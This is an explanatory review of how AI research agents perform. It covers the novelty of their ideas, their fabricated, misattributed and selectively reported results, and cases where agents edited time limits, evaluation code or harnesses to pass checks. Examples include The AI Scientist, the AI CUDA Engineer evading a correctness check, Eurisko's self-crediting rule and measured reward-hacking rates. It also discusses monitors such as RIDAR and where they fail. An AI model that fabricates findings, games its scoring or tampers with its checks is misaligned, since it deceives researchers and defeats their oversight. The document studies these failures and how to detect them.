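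Gupta and Pruthi also asked 13 experts to look for unacknowledged sources in 50 documents written by language models, including ten papers from The AI Scientist. The experts judged 36% to be copies of earlier methods or substantial borrowings from them. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the finding for 24% of the documents. In one case, a proposal used a "resonance graph" where the original paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and every part of its method matched a part of the original. That proposal had passed the automated check, and experts in an earlier study had also missed the copying.

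The 24% figure has no human baseline, because nobody checked human-written proposals for sources with the same suspicion. The models also date from 2024. The finding still matters for anyone who trains an agent on a novelty score, as Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both suggest doing with their scores. If new vocabulary raises the score, training could teach the agent to rename existing ideas.

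### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The copying went undetected in the earlier study, a large blind comparison from 2024 in which experts rated research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those of human researchers. The model wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, and the system removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

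| Average score (1–10) | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance.

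The fall in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment does not change what earlier papers contain. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how ordinary the methods were, or perhaps reviewers marked down the novelty of projects that had disappointed them. Liu and Zhai's results give some support to the second explanation. Among papers whose reviewers agreed that novelty was very high or very low, the novelty rating matched the decision to accept or reject at least 93% of the time. An expert's novelty rating is therefore partly a rating of quality, and a model trained on such ratings will learn to predict a mixture of the two.

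In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for newer results from either test and found none, so nobody knows how ideas from current models would fare. *Scientist World* (2026) scores an agent by running its method and measuring how much it improves on the one human researchers devised, without using ratings. This measures progress on a known problem, which an agent can make without a new idea.

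### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

The largest test of current agents ran for twelve weeks, from August to November 2026, and grew from one laboratory to 35. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues report it in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint in detail. People chose the models, budgets and broad topics, and the agents chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and published 936 studies on a shared server. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages and criticised one another's plans.

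People were not supposed to write code or edit papers. But according to the Vietnamese news article *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (Soha, 2026), the laboratories reported their own interventions, and nobody fully verified the reports.

In the first of two comparisons with human work, Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models score 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, with the source of each hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour and 2.08 higher on matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured replication pipeline. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

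The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agent studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting. Maier adds that 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method. Most agents only diagnosed a fault in a test they had built themselves.

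This comparison favours people, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies. But selection probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if the conferences accepted a third of submissions and no rejected paper contained anything new, about 30% of all human submissions would still have introduced something new.

The two comparisons used different papers, but together they suggest that a model's novelty rating is a coarse measure. Counting new concepts would show a large difference between agents and people, while the Gemini judges' ratings of the two differed by less than half a point.

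The agents' work also looked more rigorous in their papers than it was in their code. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. Its text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but repeated the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Nobody had reported such a collapse, so it would probably have received a high novelty score.

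### Why the agents introduced so little

Weak models are the simplest explanation. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites early work in which models' ideas seemed novel but were less feasible than people's. Stronger models may close that gap, and they already produce new results. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day. But people had posed those questions, whereas the agents in the 35 laboratories had to find their own. Ahmad and colleagues expect better models to make fewer errors in code, but think original questions will still depend on people.

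Small budgets must account for some of the gap. Most experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, and an agent that can't run large experiments will struggle to beat the best existing method. But defining a new problem or measure takes almost no compute, so small budgets explain the 11% better than they explain the 20%.

The agents may also have learned that safe work is rewarded. *Measuring the Gap* cites evidence that reviews by language models concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring, which is direct evidence that a visible score can narrow a search. The journal itself can't be the cause, because it opened only in the final week.

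The remaining explanation is that novelty measures miss conceptual change, so agents that follow them search in the wrong areas. Krenn and Champion outline the philosopher Heather Champion's account of "strong novelty", in which results count as new because of what scientists learn from them. Such results can surprise scientists, reduce "utility blindness", eliminate "deep ignorance" or change scientific concepts. Champion thinks current AI methods already achieve many of these effects.

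Measures of distance from the literature capture them poorly:

- **Surprise** depends on what people expected. The reversed sleep claim would surprise many doctors, but it scored 20.
- **Utility blindness** is, on a natural reading, a failure to see what a known thing is good for. A concept graph may help here, since a new use often joins two unlinked terms. A graph also has millions of missing links that lead nowhere.
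- **Deep ignorance** seems to cover questions nobody knew to ask. These should lie far from existing papers, but so does a link between day of birth and hearing.
- **Conceptual change** alters the terms themselves. Suppose an agent showed that "short sleep" was two unrelated conditions. A graph with one node for short sleep could not represent the discovery, and an embedding trained on older papers would probably place it among them.

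This accounts for what the scores leave out, but it explains the agents' choice of familiar topics only if the agents or their laboratories used such scores to choose ideas.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with the agents' public archive. They could score the 125 agent studies and 166 human papers with RND, a concept graph and ClaimNov, using only literature published before each one appeared. If the scores failed to identify the papers that introduced something new, the measures would be flawed, regardless of what had held the agents back.

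To find the cause, they would have to run new studies. Suppose they commissioned 600 and varied three things independently: the model (current or a year old), the computing budget (small or ten times larger), and the rule for choosing among an agent's ideas (an automated reviewer's score, a novelty score or a lottery). Each of the twelve combinations would get 50 studies. Human researchers would work on the same topics with the small budget, and all their studies would count, including the failures. After rerunning the code, experts who did not know the source of each study would search for earlier versions of its idea and record whether it introduced a new method, concept or problem.

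If weak models were the cause, the share of studies with something new would rise with the better model under every rule. If small budgets were the cause, the share would rise with the larger budget, and people on the small budget would do badly too. If reviewers rewarded safe work, the share would be higher under the lottery than under the reviewer's score. Comparing 300 studies per model, or 300 per budget, would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. The comparison between rules would be less sensitive because each rule would have only 200 studies.

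The lottery would also test the novelty scores directly. Researchers could score every idea before the draw and keep the scores hidden. The draw would then select some ideas that would have been rejected for their low scores, and the experts' verdicts would show how many of them were new.

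## Whether agents fabricate or misreport findings

An agent can have a new idea and still report false results. Novelty scores and automated reviews are mostly based on what an agent has written, so it can raise its score by exaggerating its research as well as by improving it. Suppose an agent finds that people who take a common blood-pressure medicine develop dementia less often, but the program that should confirm this in a second set of records crashes. A reviewer who reads only the text will probably mark the paper down if the agent reports the crash. The agent could instead claim that the check succeeded, and the reviewer would have no way to tell that it hadn't.

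A paper can read well and still be unsound. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had three language models each produce ten machine-learning papers from start to finish. Two automated judges that could see the code gave the papers average scores of 7.4 to 7.75 out of 10 for clarity, but only 3.35 to 4.05 for soundness.

### Four kinds of false report

A paper can misrepresent the work behind it in at least four ways, though people often call any false result from an agent a fabrication.

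| Failure | Example from the dementia study | What the agent's files contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The paper reports a second test that never ran | No such test |
| Misattribution | The paper gives the result for men as the result for everyone | The number, labelled as the result for men |
| Selective reporting | The agent tries 20 definitions of dementia and reports only the one with the largest effect | All 20 results, if the agent kept them |
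| Overclaiming | The paper says the medicine prevents dementia, but the agent found only a correlation | A correct number that cannot support the conclusion |

Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is correct. Suppose an agent trains 20 programs to predict dementia, all of them right 80% of the time in the long run, and tests each on a different group of 1,000 people. The best of the 20 will typically score about 82.4% by chance. A paper that mentions only that program will overstate its accuracy by about 2.4 points.

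### The Carnegie Mellon tests

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and the later version of The AI Scientist, two systems that can write a paper without human help. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and the systems had to develop a program to identify rows that satisfied a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

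The first test checked whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks, which are datasets for comparing methods. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets with random names that hid their difficulty. In the 945 runs where Agent Laboratory picked any, it took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, regardless of which datasets they were. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly until the researchers showed it an earlier best score for each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

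For the second test, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so an honest method could score at most about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels during training. Neither system looked at them. But in two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of The AI Scientist's 20, the system used only part of the data or made up a dataset. Four of those AI Scientist runs scored above 97%. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either. The papers that didn't disclose it misattributed scores from one dataset to another.

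In the third test, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally good measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. They found no sign of deliberate misuse, which would have meant reporting only the better-looking measure. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When one measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was the one that looked worse. The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16.

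The last test examined how each system chose which experiment to develop or report. Researchers normally make such choices using training and validation data and keep the test data for one final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their training and validation results. In half the trials, they swapped the test scores so the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst candidate had the best.

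| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let the test scores influence their choice, and The AI Scientist did so much more strongly. Any system that selects this way will tend to overstate its results.

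Shah presented the work at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint supports a narrower claim. It shows systems making up datasets and favouring good test results, but it does not show them inventing a score.

Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and added that current systems carry many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, said his team does not advocate publishing the outputs as they are. These are reasonable defences of a tool that a scientist supervises closely, but they don't help when a program picks the best of 500 results overnight, because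 it chooses before anyone reads them.

### Why the auditor needs the logs

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find these four problems in the systems' projects, half of which contained the problem in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the problems by hand, which may have made those easier or harder to find than natural ones.

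The difference is large enough to change which kind of paper an objective rewards. Suppose a text-only reviewer would give the dementia paper 6 points if it falsely claims a successful check and 4 if it admits the crash, and an auditor then cuts the score of any paper it flags to zero. The table assumes that the auditor catches false claims as often as it caught the problems in Luo and colleagues' test.

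| Auditor sees | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Expected score of the false paper | Expected score of the honest paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 1.3 | 2.8 |

An agent selected or trained on the first auditor's scores would do better by making the false claim. It would do better by reporting honestly if the second auditor scored it, although that auditor wrongly rejects 30% of the honest papers.

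### Invented results and undisclosed selection

The most widely quoted figure on fabrication is that agents produce invented or invalid results in about 80% of cases. It comes from a test of Claude Code, a coding agent running on the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten tasks from MLR-Bench. An automated judge found that the agent had based its results on made-up or placeholder data in eight of the ten tasks.

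The agent's logs showed that when an experiment crashed or software was missing, the agent often generated plausible results and carried on, even when the instructions told it not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers also noticed some of the false results, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have been close to 0.5. In a further check, people verified the judges' evidence and found faked results in more than half of the ten papers from each of two research agents. Fabrication was a serious problem in 2025, but ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, and the models are now old.

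In a more recent test, agents reported their results selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. The agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing it. After the evaluators removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

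### What was wrong in the 135 papers

Only 21 of the 135 submissions to the *Into the Unknown* benchmark passed its integrity check. To find out why, Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined all 540 judgments, four for each submission. Of these, 450 ended in an integrity failure. The submissions failed 469 of the 2,376 integrity items in the combined verdicts.

| What the item checked | Share failed |
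|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper says what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The paper is accurate about what the agent ran | 26% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no hard-coded results | 1% |
| The agent did not use outside code | 1% |

In typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge almost never flagged overt cheating. But it could catch selective reporting only if the discarded attempts had left a record, so the 5% figure may be too low.

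Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They excluded 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result and found no proper support for 53. For 47 of the 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different model or a single run instead of an average. The other six did not appear in the files, though some may have been calculations that the agent never saved. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something else.

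Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution. They may be right, but these figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When they slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 87% of the altered values still matched something in the files, or 72% with large data dumps excluded. Most invented numbers would therefore match something too. In one of their examples, the paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, so the agent might have made the multiplier up.

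Other examples look like real mix-ups, such as a paper that gave the older method's score as the new method's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few matches came from unrelated lines, but they don't give a count. They could test how much coincidence matters by mixing altered numbers into the set and counting how often annotators, unaware of the change, blame a wrong source.

A check for fabrication that searched the agent's files for each number and rejected those that were missing still accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It is better to check which run produced each number. Agents could also save each result with a descriptive label and have a program insert it into the paper instead of retyping it themselves. That would prevent most mix-ups and also make it harder to slip in an invented number.

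### Two judges, two pass rates

The verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. The official judge was GPT-6 Astra, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed five of those six and seven others, for a total of 12. Each judge was consistent when it graded the same work again, so chance variation between runs does not explain the difference.

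Both models had also competed in the benchmark, so they may favour their own company's agents as judges. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents built on Anthropic's models, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those built on openly available models third. Nobody has compared the disputed verdicts with the views of human experts, so it's unclear which judge is more accurate. The judges also used different software and had different access to files. A laboratory that uses an integrity gate should therefore name the judge and not compare pass rates from different judges.

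### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers without using a language model. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the words around them.
2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the same number.
3. It measures how well the words around the number match the label in the file.
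4. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. It certifies the original only if its label is a good enough match and beats all of theirs.

For the set of words C around the number and the set of words E in the file's label, the score is:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the sentence and the label share, and C ∪ E contains every distinct word in either. If a sentence has four relevant words and the label has five, three of them shared, the score is 3 / (√6 · √4) = 0.61. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. It certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a file listed 0.87487 as "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a setting.

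Of the 85 numbers it certified in the hand-checked sample, 78 were correct. But it certified only about 23% of all the numbers, and most of the others were also correct. In a paper with 100 numbers, it would certify about 23. If the institute rejected the other 77, it would discard about 44 correct numbers along with about 33 incorrect ones.

A language model can check some of the rest. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among numbers the team had not used for tuning, the model and the program both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. The institute could accept numbers that pass both checks and have a person check the others, starting with those that matter most to the conclusion.

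Tracing also reveals problems that a judge can miss by checking only the main results. The official judge examined only two or three items about numbers in each paper. It gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high integrity scores, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers. The program certified 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra, though it could process only four of Astra's papers.

A certified number can still come from a worthless experiment. If an agent generates fake patient data, analyses it and saves the output, every number in the paper will trace to a file. To catch this, someone has to inspect or rerun the code, as the guest editor of the agents' journal did.

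### Logs of every attempt

The harness (the program that runs the agent's code) should record every attempt as it happens, because tracing the reported numbers won't reveal attempts the agent left out. If the agent tried 20 definitions of dementia, a reader could then see all 20 and correct for the number of tests. In Luo and colleagues' audit, access to the logs and code raised the share of selective reporting detected from 32% to 67%.

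Automated science kept records of where its results came from before language models. Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, a programme that began about two decades ago with yeast genetics and stored its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form. More recently, Maier reports that the 936 agents in the study of 35 laboratories kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Records on that scale are therefore practical, but the study still had coding errors, so such records don't ensure that the underlying experiments are correct.

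### Monitoring during the run

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, built a system that can warn an agent while it works as well as audit the finished run. An audit alone can only reject the work once it is done. They first defined 14 types of violation, from made-up citations to exaggerated contributions, and had experts label examples in 60 runs. After a run, one language model reads the full record and lists possible violations. A second model checks the list and looks for anything missed. About 87% of the violations this detector reported matched the experts' labels, and it found 83% of those the experts had labelled.

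The detector flagged 3,964 violations in 300 runs by general-purpose agents on mathematical and machine-learning tasks, and 299 of the runs had at least one. Misleading reports of results and inflated claims of contribution made up 57.6% of the violations. A single exaggerated sentence can count as a violation, so one in a run need not be serious, but the average was 13 per run.

The live version uses only one language model as a monitor, so that it can keep up with the agent. The monitor reads new steps as they appear and sends a warning when it finds a violation. When the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open until the monitor has reviewed the remaining steps and gives the agent a limited number of chances to fix any problems.

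Siow and colleagues repeated 60 runs with this monitoring. The average number of violations left at the end fell 36.8%, from 14.9 to 9.4. Much of the improvement was in citations and the reporting of results. Eight of the monitored runs ended with more violations than the originals. The monitor had missed 85% of the violations left in those eight runs. The agent rarely ignored or rejected a warning.

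The detector that counted the remaining violations used the same instructions as the monitor and partly the same language model. If an agent learned to pass the monitor's checks, the detector might therefore miss violations that a person would catch. Human annotators should count the violations in a sample of the paired runs without knowing which runs were monitored.

### The objective, limited competence or training

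The objective is clearly part of the cause in Luo and colleagues' selection test, where changing only the test scores changed The AI Scientist's choices. The developers could fix this by hiding the test scores from the model that chooses. The evidence from the 35 laboratories is similar but weaker. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that agents often overstated null findings and missed errors in code when evaluation relied on the text alone.

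Limited competence explains other failures better. An agent that loses track of hundreds of files may report a number under the wrong experiment without gaining anything from it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer questions from unpublished papers. They abandoned promising directions because of poor or synthetic data, ignored a strict page limit and left more than half of one budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of fixing the work. Readers who see a caveat at least know that something is wrong, so these agents showed poor judgement more than dishonesty.

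Checking whether the errors make the paper look better or worse would help to distinguish honest mix-ups from a bias towards success. If agents attached numbers to the wrong experiments at random, about half of the 47 wrong-source numbers should make the paper look better, and a count between 17 and 30 would be consistent with that. If the count were 40, random mix-ups alone would be a very unlikely explanation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues have published their labels, so someone could do this count now.

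Neither explanation fits the MLR-Bench fabrications well. The agent had been told not to invent results, and its logs show it doing so after experiments failed. It also wasn't competing with other versions of its work for a higher score. Chen and colleagues suspect the model had learned to produce complete, error-free output at the expense of the truth. Training could teach this if agents were rewarded for finishing tasks and their methods were rarely checked. The agents in InnovationEval also knew they were selecting results, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation there.

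But such habits seem to depend partly on the setting. Maier reports that in the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. RIDAR's agents also usually responded to warnings, perhaps because fixing the problem had become the quickest way to finish.

An experiment could test all three explanations by giving agents a task they cannot complete, such as an analysis that needs a missing file. If agents invented fewer results when an honest report of failure earned full credit, the objective would be part of the cause. If they made fewer errors when a program inserted the numbers for them, limited competence would also be part of the cause. To test the effect of training, a developer would have to give the same task to versions of one model saved before and after it was trained to complete tasks. Outside researchers rarely have access to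 those versions, so developers would need to run the comparison themselves or let an independent evaluator do it.

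## Agents that changed their time limits or evaluation code

An agent that can edit files may change the conditions of its experiment, such as how long its code can run or how a program calculates the score. Suppose the health institute gives each agent two hours, enough for 40 tests, and one agent extends its limit and runs 120. If none of its hypotheses is true, a 5% significance threshold will produce about six false positives instead of two. Anyone who corrects for 40 tests will then correct for too few, even if every number in the paper is accurate.

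### The AI Scientist's time limit

In August 2024, Sakana AI announced the first version of The AI Scientist and listed some of its mistakes as "bloopers". In one run, the system added a command to its experiment script that made the script relaunch itself repeatedly. In another, the experiments ran past a time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The company's technical paper also described a run in which the system saved a copy of its model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Sakana AI advised running the system in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

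Sakana AI described the system as modifying its own execution script, and some readers took this as an early sign of AI systems escaping human limits. One outside reader compared the screenshots with the released code and concluded that the system appeared to be editing a file it had been told to edit. At that stage, The AI Scientist's task was to repeatedly revise one file, the experiment script, while a separate harness ran each revision. The time limit in the screenshot appears to have been inside the experiment script. In the released version, it is in the harness, which the system cannot edit. None of the known instructions mentioned the limit.

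The relaunching script has a similar explanation. The system was told in its instructions that "we will run" a certain command after each change, meaning that the harness would run it. The system seems to have read this as a request to include the command in its change, and it wrote in a note that the edit would start the next experiment automatically. Saving so many copies of the model wasted time and storage and did not benefit the system.

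The screenshots match none of the published logs, and the time-limit edit seems to come from an earlier version of the code that outsiders have not seen. That version might have contained a comment with an instruction not to change the limit. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without the original files and instructions.

Others replied that an agent's reason for changing a limit hardly matters. A junior engineer who lengthens a timeout to make a failing test pass may not intend to deceive anyone, but the original limit no longer applies. An agent that treats every limit as an obstacle could also change one that protects something important. This is a good argument for putting limits where an agent can't change them. It supports fewer conclusions about the agent's character, because a system told to revise a file has some reason to think it may change anything in the file.

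### The AI CUDA Engineer

The company's next case led it to publish false results. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on Nvidia's graphics processors. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company claimed that the system's kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Where fast kernels already existed, the company claimed up to a fivefold gain. It had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

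Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. One user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had in effect graded its own work, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The company then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and that it could find other exploits. The company apologised, strengthened its evaluation harness and promised to revise the paper.

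We can explain this result without knowing what the system understood. The system generated many kernels, kept the fastest and combined them. If one kernel in 1,000 happens to avoid the correctness check and therefore looks 50 times faster than it is, a search that keeps the fastest kernel will keep that one and discard the other 999.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

Douglas Lenat had run into the same problem four decades earlier with Eurisko, the successor to his mathematics program AM. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb for making discoveries and gave each a worth of up to 1,000. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules the program produced, H59, quickly reached 999, and he could not see why. H59 turned out to be adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture.

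This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

H59 succeeded because Eurisko rewarded whatever names appeared in a record that its rules could edit. H59 was a few lines of code with no understanding of what credit was for, so it could not have misunderstood or defied Lenat.

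### How often agents exploit their evaluation

These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but they give no idea how common it is. Since 2025, several groups have measured it.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and test files that the agents could edit. On the 145 clear problems, no agent altered the tests or wrote the expected answers into its program more than 2.1% of the time. In the other nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. For example, one test accepted only the number 20250126 where any positive whole number was correct. The agents wrote in the expected answers for two to four of these nine problems.

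The evaluation group METR found a similar gap when it tested OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring program, which may have made it easier both to think of bypassing the program and to do so. METR adds that the research tasks may simply have been harder.

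*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks, with one session per task. Some tasks called for a specific piece of software, while others covered a whole research project, from design to reported result. The instructions set each model a pass mark to reach and neither allowed nor forbade gaming the score. Each model gamed at least three tasks.

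| Study | Setting with the lower rate | Setting with the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, three agents | 0.7–2.1% (clear problems) | 22–44% (faulty or ambiguous tests) |
| METR, o3 | 0.7% (software tasks) | About 30% (research tasks with visible scoring) |
| Huang and colleagues, 17 models | 2.9% (building specified software) | 30.5% (open-ended research) |

The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the agents. But within each study, the setting changed the rate by a factor of ten or more. Huang and colleagues found that the task mattered much more than the choice of model. Their 30.5% includes exploits that don't tamper with code. In one task, for example, every participating model designed its own evaluation and then graded itself.

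Other settings produce much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, and published the results in late 2025. Models had succeeded by cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of the logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. They looked up answers online, disabled checks or crashed a server instead of breaking into it by the intended route. These figures are lower bounds, since the search covered only successful cheating and may have missed some. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, the judge almost never flagged overt cheating either, though those agents had no time limit to extend.

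The highest rate of tampering with evaluation code comes from Atinafu and Cohen's *RewardHackingAgents* (2026). They asked agents to improve a score in three machine-learning tasks and left the scoring program among the files the agents could edit. With each of the two language models tested, the agents tried to change the program in half of the runs. This rate could also arise if one of the two agent designs always edited the file and the other never did. In addition, the models were small and old, the instructions did not forbid the edit, and any change to the scoring program counted as an attempt.

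In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined runs that developers had already published. An AI auditor found at least one suspect change in 29.6% of the iterations of ScientistOne, a research system that can edit its own workspace. In an earlier test on other code, the auditor caught about 75% of the tampering that the team had planted and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits planted alongside it. Some of the ScientistOne findings are probably false alarms, because an iteration can contain many edits, and there were only 17 findings in all. In four systems that rewrite their own harness to improve, the share of iterations with a suspect change ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%.

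### Misunderstanding, an unstated limit or a broken rule

An agent might lengthen its time limit because it misunderstood the task, because nobody had said the limit was fixed, or because it knowingly broke a rule to raise its score. The edited line of code could be identical in all three cases, but each explanation implies different behavior in the rest of the run.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit |
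|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | Some edits bring no benefit or harm the run, and clearer instructions reduce them | The relaunching script and the terabyte of saved models |
| Nobody stated the limit | The edits mostly stop once the instructions contain a rule | Probably The AI Scientist's time limit |
| The agent pursued the score against a known rule | The edits continue after the agent reads the rule, and its reasoning may mention the rule | Some runs of o3 and of newer models in security tests |

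Gabor and colleagues recorded an edit much like The AI Scientist's. After a first round of tests failed, Google's Gemini agent rewrote the test script, and the new version had no time limit. In its recorded reasoning, the agent attributed the failure to the way the script handled input and output. Its solution was correct and also passed the original tests, so it gained nothing from the change. Gabor and colleagues still counted the edit as reward hacking, but it seems more likely to have been a mistaken attempt to fix the script. In five other runs, the same agent deleted the test script after passing, apparently as routine cleanup.

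Unstated limits probably account for much of this behaviour in open-ended research tasks, where an agent has to make many choices that its instructions don't cover. Huang and colleagues tried to find the point at which gaming began in 57 runs and succeeded in 51. In 27 of these, the gaming began after the agent noticed something such as visible test answers or a lax scoring rule. Half of the runs were at least 71% complete when the gaming began. No version of the tasks prohibited gaming, so the experiment cannot show how many of these agents would have obeyed a ban.

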